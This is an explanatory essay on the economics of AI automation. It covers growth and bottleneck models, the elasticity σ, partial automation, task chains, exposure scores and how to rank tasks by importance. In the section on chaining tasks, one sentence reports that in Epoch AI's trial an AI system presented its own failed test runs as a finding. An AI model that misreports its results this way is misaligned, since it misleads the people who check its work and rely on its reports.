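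The estimates have changed between versions. In the main case, output by 2060 was 19% above trend in the January version and 13% above trend in the March version. Balsinde's (2026) summary of the pair's February talk, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, put infinite income about two centuries away under total automation. Another version followed in May. Jones's slides from that month raised growth in the faster simulation to 13%, which it reaches by 2040, but barely changed the slower simulation.

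The slower simulation is also closer to explosive growth than its graphs suggest. The outcome depends on Φ (phi), which measures how strongly ideas lead to more ideas through automation. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and accelerates without limit if it is above 1. Φ is about 2 in the faster simulation and 0.95 in the slower one, where growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. Since Φ depends on ChatGPT's automation rate, a modest error in that rate could put Φ above 1. Growth would then keep accelerating in the long run, though the next few decades would look much the same.

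### The dispute over σ

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, criticized many arguments against explosive growth, including those based on bottlenecks, for not calculating the size of the effect. Jones and Tonetti do estimate how much bottlenecks limit growth, so critics can now dispute specific numbers.

The rise in output depends heavily on σ. In the cognitive-work example, if workers are not reallocated, output rises by 14% when σ is one quarter but more than triples when σ is three quarters. Jones and Tonetti rely on published estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks really are.

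Spending on computers is separate evidence that σ is not above 1. Computing power has become vastly cheaper and spread into almost every kind of work, so if σ were above 1, computers should account for a growing share of income. Instead, their share of US private business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Business investment in computer equipment and software now peaks at around 4% of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, and households spend many times more on housing or health care.

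This is good evidence that σ was below 1 for past computers, which needed a person to decide what to compute, but weaker evidence about machines that make such decisions themselves. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that AI may change quantities the model treats as fixed, such as how productively research turns into ideas. The model also spreads new ideas across all tasks in a set pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever task was holding them up. It also has no separate stock of AI ideas that could improve AI directly. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

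*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), by the investor and blogger Bayesian Investor, makes a different objection, that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If the scarce input is robots, and robots can build robots, the economy can make more of it. Jones and Tonetti's equations support this, since they imply that growth explodes once machines can do every task. But the argument works only for inputs that machines can make more of. Land and natural resources could still limit output, and σ would then matter as much as before.

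### New tasks, reorganisation and the pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, although some tasks, such as entering data into a spreadsheet, didn't exist in 1900. They argue that when tasks are complements, adding one could easily lower output, because it is one more thing that can hold up the rest. They prefer to treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They also tried a version of the model with new goods that require new tasks, and say it gave many of the same predictions. Their historical data can't show whether a fixed list is a reasonable assumption, because they asked ChatGPT only for tasks that already existed in 1950.

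Slow growth might also be due more to badly organised firms than to any fixed relation between tasks. According to the notes in the *'tech economics' directory*, an online collection of readings, companies are so used to building their processes around people that they must redesign those processes before they can benefit from automation. Electricity is the usual example. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate Banking Committee that American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, some sixty years after Edison's first lighting experiments.

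Jones uses the same history to argue for patience, since electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. The need to reorganise makes a sudden jump in output next year unlikely, but it also means the gain formula, which holds everything else constant, can understate the gain once firms have reorganised around the new machines. According to the directory's notes, a crisis can also make firms adopt an existing technology abruptly.

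Sources disagree most about pace. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year across private business, and about 4% in the computer industry. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. They regard their two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. Jones cites self-driving cars as an example of slow progress, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Bayesian Investor, by contrast, expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

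AI systems' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen far faster than either automation rate. However, the index measures what AI can do on self-contained digital projects, while Jones and Tonetti try to measure what firms have handed to machines, including physical work. The scores cast doubt on the idea that cognitive tasks will be automated at only 2% or even 4% a year, but they are weak evidence about the work of electricians and kindergarten teachers, which Jones and Tonetti give as examples of work that people may keep for decades.

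Forecasts for the near future also vary. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that raises the figure to 0.7 points. *GATE* (2025) takes another approach and models the AI industry itself. It simulates investment in computing, the division of computers between training AI and running it, and research that makes hardware and software more efficient, then links the resulting AI capabilities to the automation of tasks. The pace of automation in *GATE* therefore depends on assumptions about AI development, which users can change, instead of on the history of other machines.

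### Bottleneck work and other work

In Jones and Tonetti's production function, every task is essential, so output has a ceiling if the amount of any task, however minor, stays fixed. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops this assumption and distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth to continue unhindered, from supplementary work, which is not.

Bara (2025) restates the exact definition of a bottleneck in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task done or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Generating electricity is probably a bottleneck, but playing the piano in restaurants probably isn't, because the rest of the economy could grow indefinitely with the same number of pianists.

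Restrepo assumes that computers can do any work, given enough computing power. As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that much of today's work "may not be essential for future growth and may ...".

An economy could leave many jobs to people and still have its growth driven by computing power, provided that none of those jobs was a bottleneck. The gap between partial and total automation is therefore less important than Karnofsky's critics feared. But you can't tell from a task's share of costs whether it is a bottleneck. A country may spend more on restaurant meals than on maintaining its power lines, yet need more electricity, not more waiters, to grow.

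Workers' share of income would not rise with this kind of growth. In *We Won't be Missed*, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. Workers don't necessarily become poorer, but nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of computers.

Bara changes the assumption that computers can do every bottleneck task at a finite cost. If some physical bottleneck always needs people, labour keeps a constant share of income. In Bara's example, cognitive and physical work each account for half of output. Machines take over the cognitive half after about 12 years and the physical half after about 92 years, and workers earn half of all income in between. The timing comes from rough guesses about how much computing each kind of work requires.

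The constant share depends on σ, which Bara sets to 1. With σ below 1, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, the last human tasks would become so scarce relative to everything else that labour's share would rise towards 100%, while growth slowed to the pace at which people improve. So if even one essential task always needed a person, workers could end up with nearly all the income in an economy that had almost stopped growing. Without such a task, the economy could grow explosively and workers' share would shrink to almost nothing.

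## Why do firms often automate only part of a job?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task once machines can do it as cheaply as people. Real firms can also buy a system that does most of a task and pay people to do the rest. This is often the cheapest option, even when a system that could do the whole task is available.

### The price of accuracy

AI systems become more accurate with more training data, more computing and larger models, but each increase helps less than the last. Getting from 98% to 99% accuracy may take far more data than getting from 80% to 90%. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) conclude from this pattern that a firm should keep improving its system only while the next gain in accuracy costs less than the labour it saves.

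Suppose a factory pays people $100,000 a year to inspect parts for defects, and a camera system could do some or all of the work. (The figures are invented.)

| Inspection done by the system | System cost per year | Wages for the rest | Total for one factory | Total for each of 100 factories sharing a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 | $20,150 |
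| 90% | $22,000 | $10,000 | $32,000 | $10,220 |
| 99% | $60,000 | $1,000 | $61,000 | $1,600 |
| 100% | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $1,200 |

A factory that pays for its own system does best at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% costs an extra $7,000 and saves $10,000 in wages, but going on to 99% costs another $38,000 and saves only $9,000. A small workshop that spends $10,000 a year on inspection would buy nothing, because even the cheapest system costs more than that. If a hundred factories split the cost of one system, full automation is the cheapest option for all of them. (The example ignores the computing needed for each inspection, which sharing doesn't reduce.)

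Li and colleagues estimate how much labour a given level of accuracy saves by measuring the uncertainty that somebody has to remove to complete a task. Their measure, entropy, is the natural logarithm of the number of options when all are equally likely. A zoologist who has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species starts with an entropy of 6.2. If software narrows the list to five equally likely species, the entropy falls to 1.6, so by this measure the software has done 74% of the work. The main evidence for equating entropy with labour is that people's reaction times in psychology experiments rise in line with entropy. But those experiments are very different from professional work, and the measure leaves out the time it takes to find out whether the right species is on the shortlist.

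Li and colleagues estimated the cost of accuracy by training an image-recognition model in 80 configurations. Their fitted curves imply that a small system could save 80% of the labour of choosing between two options, but only 35% when there are 500 options. With four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large, the savings rise to 91% for two options and 75% for 500.

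They then applied these estimates to 420 visual tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In late 2023 they asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes at such tasks, and used the answers to set the accuracy a machine would need. The paper calls the respondents domain experts, but they needed only two years of work experience and familiarity with the occupation. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task requires and how many options each judgement has, and researchers reviewed the estimates.

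If each firm had to build its own systems, only about 11% of this visual work, measured by wages and benefits, would be cost-effective to automate. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most are too small to recover the cost.

If the whole US economy shared one system for each task, it would pay to automate 99.6% of the visual work, and 95.8% would be fully automated. Even then, the savings would be less than 4% of all US labour costs, since most work isn't visual.

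Complicated tasks stay only partly automated for longer. If firms shared systems within each industry, software would save airport security screeners 24% of their working time. Nearly all of that saving would come from full automation, because their tasks involve few categories. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on two visual tasks with about 250 categories each, and partial automation alone would save less than half of that time.

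Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation often lasts instead of leading to full automation. Their figures support this mainly for firms that build systems for themselves. Language models are closer to systems that firms share, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same model to everyone. However, each customer still has to connect the model to its own records and procedures, and that cost is harder to share. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 95.8% figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that one system suits every firm that does the task.

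### When task qualities multiply

The factory could add up its savings because a camera that inspects one part doesn't affect the inspection of the next. But in many jobs, a mistake in one task makes the others less valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's O-ring theory to such jobs by multiplying the qualities of the tasks together.

Suppose a job has ten tasks, and a worker does each at a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The quality of the whole job is the product of the ten, or 0.35. If a machine does one task perfectly and nothing else changes, the quality rises to 0.39. If machines do nine tasks perfectly, it is 0.90. Perfecting the first task adds only 0.04, while perfecting the tenth would add 0.10, because the other nine tasks no longer reduce the quality of the whole.

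This leaves out the time that the machine frees. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed number of hours and divides them equally among the tasks that remain. The blog aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out a version in which quality is proportional to time:

```
before:  (a × h/n)^n
after:   θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)
```

Here h is the worker's hours, n the number of tasks, a the quality that an hour of work produces, k the number of tasks machines take over, and θ (theta) the quality of the machines' work. If a machine takes over one of ten tasks, the worker has a ninth more time for each of the others, which raises their quality from 0.9 to 1.0. If the machine does its task perfectly, output is then 1, compared with 0.39 if the quality of the other nine tasks had stayed at 0.9.

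A gain that large depends on quality rising in proportion to time, which it seldom does. Someone who already proofreads a contract carefully won't catch many more errors by spending 11% longer on it. But a small improvement matters when it applies to nine tasks. If the extra time raises the quality of each only from 0.90 to 0.92, output is 0.47, so the freed time adds more than twice as much to output as the machine's perfect work does.

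The formula also gives a reason to automate only part of a job. If a machine takes over one of the ten tasks, it needs to be only 39% as good as the worker to keep total output the same, because the worker does the other nine better. Machines that take over five tasks need to be 50% as good, and those that take over nine need to be 77% as good. To replace the worker entirely, they must be just as good as the worker. Machines of the same mediocre quality can therefore raise output if they take over one task but lower it if they take over nine.

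Some direct evidence suggests that people do better work when they have fewer tasks. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment in which supermarket cashiers alternated between their usual job and scanning purchases without taking payment. They scanned more than 10% faster when they did not take payment, and neither faster customers nor practice explained the difference. Scanning is a simple task and the experiment measured speed, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a lawyer with less document review gives better advice.

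### Wages, jobs and the last task

Partial automation can raise wages because the firm gets more from each hour a person works. If machines do nine of ten tasks perfectly, any improvement in the tenth raises output by the same amount, because errors in the other nine no longer reduce it. Firms that compete for workers may then pay more for people who do the tenth task well.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the day on strategy, and better or cheaper advice might attract more clients. But if clients don't want much more legal advice, firms will need fewer lawyers. The number of jobs depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. In an example from aleximas, ten workers who each made one calculator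 a day can now make ten each. If customers still want only ten a day, nine workers lose their jobs.

Firms also have an unusually strong incentive to automate the last task in a job. Suppose automating any one task costs $10 million. If nineteen other tasks still need a person, the firm must keep its workers, but if only that task is left, automating it saves all their wages. For this reason, aleximas considers long-haul truck drivers more at risk than management consultants, although consultants have more tasks that AI can do. Most of a truck driver's work is a single task, while a consultant has seven or eight that depend on one another.

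Gans writes that as full automation comes within reach, the effect on wages becomes harder to predict, because a worker may become more valuable to the firm and easier to replace at the same time.

### Why adoption can come in jumps

Automating a few tasks sometimes brings no benefit. *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) shows how this can happen when doing one task makes people better at another. Suppose an accountant learns to recognise strange transactions by entering ordinary ones. If software can enter transactions but can't judge the strange ones, the accountant may keep entering some by hand for practice, and the firm's output hardly changes. Once software can judge strange transactions too, nobody needs the practice, and the firm can automate both tasks.

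In Trammell's model, the first few tasks automated in such a group add little or nothing to output, and the rest add more. The gain is even larger if machines also learn by doing and can handle a wider range of tasks than any one person.

The need to check AI's work can have a similar effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who chooses a business question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the middle three steps in a row, with the data scientist checking only the report. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain. One check covers several steps, but every step has to succeed.

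They give an example with three steps, in which the AI repeats its work until a person's check finds it acceptable. The units of time are arbitrary, so take them as minutes:

| Step | Doing it by hand | Prompting the AI and checking its output once | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is handled separately, the first two are faster by hand. The second would take an average of 11.7 minutes with AI (3.5 ÷ 0.3). The third is faster with AI, at 4.4 minutes, which brings the total to 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps in a chain, it succeeds only 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), but each attempt needs only one four-minute check, so the average total is about 15.6 minutes (4 ÷ 0.2565). The fastest option is therefore to give AI all three steps, even though a person would do the first two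 faster if each were handled separately.

This requires a check of the final output that catches mistakes from every earlier step and takes no longer than checking the last step alone. Many checks aren't that good. In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed test runs as a finding, and someone who read only the conclusion could easily have missed the problem. If the checker has to go back through the data and the analysis, a chain saves much less time.

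Chains also make the order of the work matter. In another example, Demirer and colleagues take four steps that would need 28 minutes by hand, two of which AI does fairly well. Using AI saves no time if those two steps alternate with harder ones, but a chain cuts the total to about 24 minutes if they are next to each other. An earlier version of the paper compares lecturing with tutoring. Someone preparing a lecture can hand over the research, slides and examples together, but a tutor does these in short bursts between a student's questions.

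Chains can make AI's value to a firm change suddenly as AI improves. In a third example, with only two steps, AI quality is the AI's chance of success on the easier step. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easier step, and the time falls slowly to a little over 10 minutes. Above 0.92, the firm saves more time by chaining both steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality reaches 1.

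To look for chains in practice, Demirer and colleagues matched records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to the tasks in O*NET. The database doesn't give the order of tasks, so they used GPT-5-mini to generate a plausible one. Runs of neighbouring tasks that people did with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than in randomly shuffled versions. People were also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task just before or after, even in comparisons within similar occupations or similar kinds of activity.

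Demirer and colleagues also studied business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in order. Where the steps suited to AI were more scattered, people used AI for a smaller share of the work. They found no clear effect across O*NET occupations, perhaps because the order there was only an estimate from GPT-5-mini.

This evidence fits the theory but doesn't prove that chains are the cause. Neighbouring tasks may both suit AI for a reason the comparisons don't account for, such as using the same documents. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, so most runs were a single task and long chains were rare.

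Adoption could jump even if AI improved steadily. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 3,000 text-based tasks. The researchers found broad, gradual progress with few sudden leaps, and projected that by 2029 AI would complete most such tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 80% to 95% of the time.

Gradual progress on single steps can bring rapid progress on whole projects. If a project succeeds only when all ten of its steps do, raising the success rate of each step from 69% to 91.5% raises the share of successful projects from about 2.5% to 41%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by that much in about a year. Real projects vary too much for this calculation to explain the rise, but it shows why people who test AI on complete projects could see a leap while people who test single steps see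 steady improvement.

Krass also cites a 2026 survey in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms. We would expect this result if most firms had not yet reached the point where reorganising is worthwhile, but also if AI weren't much use to them, so we can't use the survey to choose between these explanations.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

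Wages also depend on who can do the tasks that remain. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automating the more expert part of a job has the opposite effects of automating the less expert part.

Over the past 40 years, computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks were left with problems and decisions that require training. Fewer people could do the job, so wages rose and employment fell. The inventory clerks were left mostly with counting and weighing stock, which more people could do, so wages fell and employment rose. Krass reports that Autor and Thompson's model correctly predicted these changes in both occupations. Satellite navigation had a similar effect on driving for hire. London taxi drivers still have to memorise the city's streets, but Uber drivers can follow directions on a phone, and Uber and Lyft drivers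 now far outnumber taxi drivers.

Gans and Goldfarb's argument about wages is weaker when almost anyone can do the remaining tasks. Freed time may make those tasks more valuable to the firm, but competition among workers will keep wages down. An accountant who spends the whole week on unusual transactions is in a better position than one who spends it chasing clients for receipts.

Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. Demirer and colleagues argue that a university pays a professor to wipe the board because finding a lower-paid worker and waiting for them mid-lecture would cost more than having the professor do it. Automation changes which tasks are worth combining. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that automation tends to split a job when the machine has a standard interface that anyone can use, and can widen the job when running the machine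 requires knowledge of the surrounding work.

For example, a hospital whose AI reads scans might create one job that covers both consulting with other doctors and supervising the AI, or hire a specialist for each. A study that assumes radiologists will keep their current tasks would miss both possibilities.

### How long partial automation lasts

At the prices in the table, the factory's best choice is to automate 90% of inspection. If systems become ten times cheaper, the best choice rises to 99%, at a total cost of $7,000, compared with $12,000 for full automation. If they become ten times cheaper again, full automation costs $1,200 and is the cheapest option. Falling costs can therefore greatly reduce the human share of the work before they eliminate it.

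However, this assumes that the factory can hire someone for 1% of the inspection work. If it has to keep a full-time inspector at $50,000 a year, it will switch to full automation much sooner. It might avoid paying a full-time salary for so little work by giving the inspector leftover tasks from several other jobs. Partial automation is therefore likely to last longer in firms that can combine leftover tasks this way.

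Partial automation should also last where few firms could share a system, either because the task is rare or because it differs so much between firms that each would need its own. Expensive checking also keeps people involved, because AI can't work through a chain of steps unsupervised if someone has to inspect each one. But these obstacles only delay further automation, and all of them weaken as general-purpose AI becomes more reliable and easier to adapt.

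*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) suggests that partial automation could be temporary. In its model, machines become more productive by learning from data. Automation keeps increasing and eventually becomes complete even when tasks are complements, which might seem to protect the people who do the last few.

That result doesn't cover tasks that people keep for reasons other than cost, such as signing accounts where the law requires a human signature.

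## How can one tell which cognitive tasks matter most?

A firm decides what to automate by comparing the price of a machine with the wages it saves. This gives some idea of which tasks machines will take over first, but not of how much will change when they do. Software can easily write meeting minutes, but that changes little if nobody reads them. A task that can't be automated for years may delay work across half a company.

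### What exposure scores leave out

The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Human and AI judges decided whether a language model would let people do each work activity in O*NET in half the time or less without loss of quality. By this standard, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how later studies have used the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues to judge which workers need protection and which regions are at risk. But those scores measure only whether a model could speed up an activity, so an activity gets the same score whether nobody uses its product or a thousand people need it urgently.

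The scores are not a very stable measure of ease either. When researchers had three newer models apply the same rules, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and the scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine thinking with physical work. O*NET also has no separate category for data workers, who label and write material for training AI, so the scores miss some of the work that makes other automation possible.

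Six other properties are better guides to the consequences of automating a task: the task's share of costs, how much other work waits on it, whether its output helps to automate further tasks, how many fields use it, how much effort it takes to check, and how much harm errors or misuse would cause. Any of these can mislead when used alone.

### Cost share and Hulten's theorem

Cost share is the easiest to measure. You multiply the hours people spend on a task by their hourly pay, add the cost of any machines they use for it, and divide by total costs.

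Economists take this number seriously because of a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a perfectly competitive economy, a small improvement in one producer's productivity raises total productivity by the size of the improvement multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP. If a task costs 5% of GDP and people become 1% better at it, the whole economy becomes 0.05% more productive.

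The economist David Baqaee explains the reasoning in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021). Under perfect competition, firms pay for each input what one more unit of it is worth to them, so their spending shows how much output depends on it. Workers and machines are already where they are most useful, so moving a few of them makes almost no difference. For small changes, therefore, one doesn't need to know about supply chains or substitutes.

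*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of the theorem to estimate AI's effect on GDP from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving on each. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines this method with a forecast of how quickly firms will adopt AI. The LessWrong post *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect GDP, such as faster research and development.

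Cost share can also mislead when a change is large. Electricity production and Walmart each have sales of about 3% of US GDP, so a 1% improvement in either should be worth about the same. But if half of Walmart's shops closed, customers would go elsewhere, whereas losing half the electricity supply would be a disaster. Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed that the two cases can be told apart by how spending changes in a shortage. Electricity's share would rise sharply, while Walmart's would fall. Allowing for such changes almost tripled their estimate of how much the 1970s oil shocks affected output.

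Large improvements have the opposite problem, because the gains level off. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Tonetti), considers research in which machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of spending. Making those inputs 1% better speeds up progress by a third of 1%. With σ at one half, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast even if those inputs were infinitely good. If AI can do only half of what they do, and telescopes, centrifuges and buildings do the rest, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

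### Work that waits

One can tell how much depends on a task by asking what would stop if nobody did it for a week. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which proposes a way to describe workplace tasks in tests of AI, distinguishes three forms of dependence. With pooled dependence, two departments contribute to the same whole but exchange nothing directly. With sequential dependence, one department can't start until another has finished. With reciprocal dependence, the work goes back and forth between them. The classification excludes steps within one worker's own task because they don't keep anyone else waiting.

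Companies can get some of this information from software that logs each step of a process. Demirer and colleagues used such logs to test task orders generated by a language model, and found that the model got much of the order right. If the logs include times, they also show how long work sits in each queue.

The number of people who can do a task matters too. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models an economy in which AI tools change which tasks people can do with their existing skills, and workers then move to wherever wages are best. In the model, total productivity is particularly sensitive to tasks with few workers, because these create bottlenecks. Wage inequality depends instead on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A tool that lets more people do a bottleneck task could therefore raise output a great deal without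 replacing anybody, and might raise or lower inequality.

Having few people who can do a task matters when work piles up waiting for them. The small number alone proves little, since some jobs, such as lighthouse keeping, have few workers because few are needed. Even a long queue may hold up less work than it seems to, because the people waiting often have something else to do. An accountant waiting for one client's receipts can run another client's payroll.

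### Tasks that help to automate other tasks

Automating some tasks makes further automation cheaper. AI research is the main example, but automating ordinary work can have a similar effect by producing data. A system that processes insurance claims records each claim and its outcome, and developers can use those records to train the next system.

*Data-Driven Automation* turns this into a growth model. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of relevant data and η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1. The paper's simulations set η at 0.2, so doubling the data makes machines 15% more productive at the task. Each unit of work adds to the data for that task, whether a person or a machine does it, and some of that data may help with other tasks. For example, data on mathematical reasoning might help with many kinds of work, and writing might benefit from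 many kinds of data.

These spillovers can determine how far automation goes. If every task receives useful data from every other, even indirectly through a long chain of tasks, machines eventually take over all of them, whatever the value of σ. Without spillovers, automation can stop partway when tasks are very good substitutes (σ above 1/η, which is 5 in the simulations). Firms then put most of their machines into the few tasks that already have plenty of data, which widens the gap between those tasks and the rest.

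However, "eventually" can be a very long time. In the version without spillovers and with a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people shrinks in the long run in proportion to t^(−η/(1 − η)), where t is time. If η is 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so the share left to people at year 100 would not halve until about year 1,600.

Developers can measure spillovers by training a model on one task and testing it on another. *Data-Driven Automation* cites evidence that training on a task helps with new data on the same kind of task, and mixed evidence on whether it helps with other kinds.

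A strong feedback loop can still leave most work unautomated. In one version of the model, a core of closely related tasks produces data that mainly improves the core and does little for the rest of the economy. Programming could turn out like this, since records of how people fix code may be of little use for training a system to run a hospital ward. Firms also tend to automate in an inefficient order because they ignore how their data could help others. Unless tasks are very good substitutes for one another, an ideal planner would initially assign more machines than firms do to tasks with little data.

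### How many fields use the task

Improving a task that people do in many occupations can have a wide effect, even if each person spends little time on it. O*NET lists work activities by occupation, so one can roughly measure how widespread an activity is by counting the occupations, across different industries, that include it.

But speeding up a widely used task doesn't necessarily bring large benefits. Arithmetic is part of almost every science, and computers have already made it many orders of magnitude faster. Benjamin Jones writes that inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not grown at anything like that rate. He suggests using such episodes as a test: if people became vastly better at an important task and progress did not explode, other tasks must have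 been holding it back.

### Checking cost and harm

A sudoku puzzle may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check, while a population forecast for 2050 may take an afternoon to write, but nobody can check it fully until 2050. To compare how long tasks take to check relative to how long they take to do, you could plant errors in finished work, time how long competent reviewers take to find them, and divide that by the time the work took.

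In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) sort work by what it costs to automate and what it costs to verify. Chat, images and short pieces of code were among the first uses of AI to spread widely, they argue, because people could check the results in seconds. Work that is cheap to automate falls into the "Safe Industrial Zone" if it is affordable to check and the "Runaway Risk Zone" if it is not. Their other two zones cover work that is hard to automate. In the runaway zone, a firm may profit from using AI whose work nobody has verified, and automation can increase measured output without producing much of value.

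A task can seem easy to check when the check measures the wrong thing. A company can easily count how many customers rate a chatbot's tax advice five stars, but the ratings don't show whether the advice was correct. Asking a second AI system to check the first also makes checking look easy, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence because the two systems may share the same blind spots.

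The harm from mistakes depends on how often they happen, how much damage each one does, and how far the damage spreads before someone notices. Insurance claims provide some of this data for professions such as medicine and engineering. The risk of misuse depends partly on what prevents people from doing the same harm now. If the obstacle is a rare skill, such as finding flaws in banking software, automating that skill removes the obstacle for attackers as well as defenders. Cost share leaves out most of these harms, because a firm that uses unchecked AI keeps the profit while other people bear much of the risk.

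Past records are a poor guide to disasters that have never happened. Danger is also not always a reason to keep a task for people. Doctors prescribe wrong doses too, for example, so a hospital needs to compare a machine's errors with theirs.

### Three tasks over ten years

The properties can rank tasks in different orders. Imagine an economy with the following three tasks (all the numbers are invented):

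- Routine correspondence takes 5% of wages, and nothing waits on it.
- Technical approvals take 0.5% of wages, but half of all other work waits on them. People who do that work lose five hours of each forty-hour week to waiting.
- Preparing training data for AI takes 0.1% of wages. Automating it makes further automation 10% cheaper each year. As a result, another 2% of all work reaches the point each year where machines cost the same as people, and its cost then falls by 10% a year.

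Suppose machines can do any one of these tasks for a tenth of its present cost. Automating approvals also ends the waiting, which cuts the cost of half of all other work by 12.5%. If workers can move freely to other tasks, output grows by a factor of

```
(s₁c₁^(1−σ) + s₂c₂^(1−σ) + …)^(−1/(1−σ))
```

Here s₁ is a task's share of wages before the change, and c₁ is its new cost as a fraction of the old one. For correspondence, with σ at 0.3, the formula gives (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1^0.7)^(−1/0.7), or 1.06. The table shows the increase in output from automating each task alone, with σ at either end of the range that contains most published estimates.

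| Task automated | σ = 0.3, year 1 | σ = 0.3, year 5 | σ = 0.3, year 10 | σ = 0.7, year 1 | σ = 0.7, year 5 | σ = 0.7, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Approvals | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Training data | 0.1% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

By cost share, correspondence is ten times as important as approvals and fifty times as important as training data. Yet when σ is 0.3, automating approvals raises output more than automating correspondence does, right from the start. Correspondence is the more valuable of the two to automate when σ is 0.7, because people can more easily substitute automated letters for other things, such as meetings. The gain from automating approvals barely depends on σ, since it comes from time saved across half of all other work.

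Training data ranks last for most of the decade and first in year 10, for either value of σ. By year 15 its gain would be about 19% or 22%, depending on σ. But it would still rank last by total output over the ten years. With σ at 0.3, its gains add up to about 32% of one year's original output, compared with 60% for correspondence and 73% for approvals. Its first place in year 10 also depends on how much work becomes ready for automation each year, which nobody knows in advance. If that were 1% instead of 2%, training data would add only about 4% in year 10 and would still be last.

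The approvals case does not meet the conditions of Hulten's theorem. Waiting wastes about 6% of all wages, twelve times what approvals cost, so in a perfectly competitive economy firms would already have hired more people to handle approvals. Something must be stopping them, perhaps a licence that takes years to earn, or a rule that charges approvals to one department and the cost of waiting to another. When a cheap task delays a lot of expensive work, it is worth looking for the obstacle, because removing it may be easier than automating the task.

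The need to check automated work could change the order again. If the same few people had to check every automated approval, and each check took as long as an approval does now, the queue would remain and almost all of the 7.3% would disappear.

### The next bottleneck

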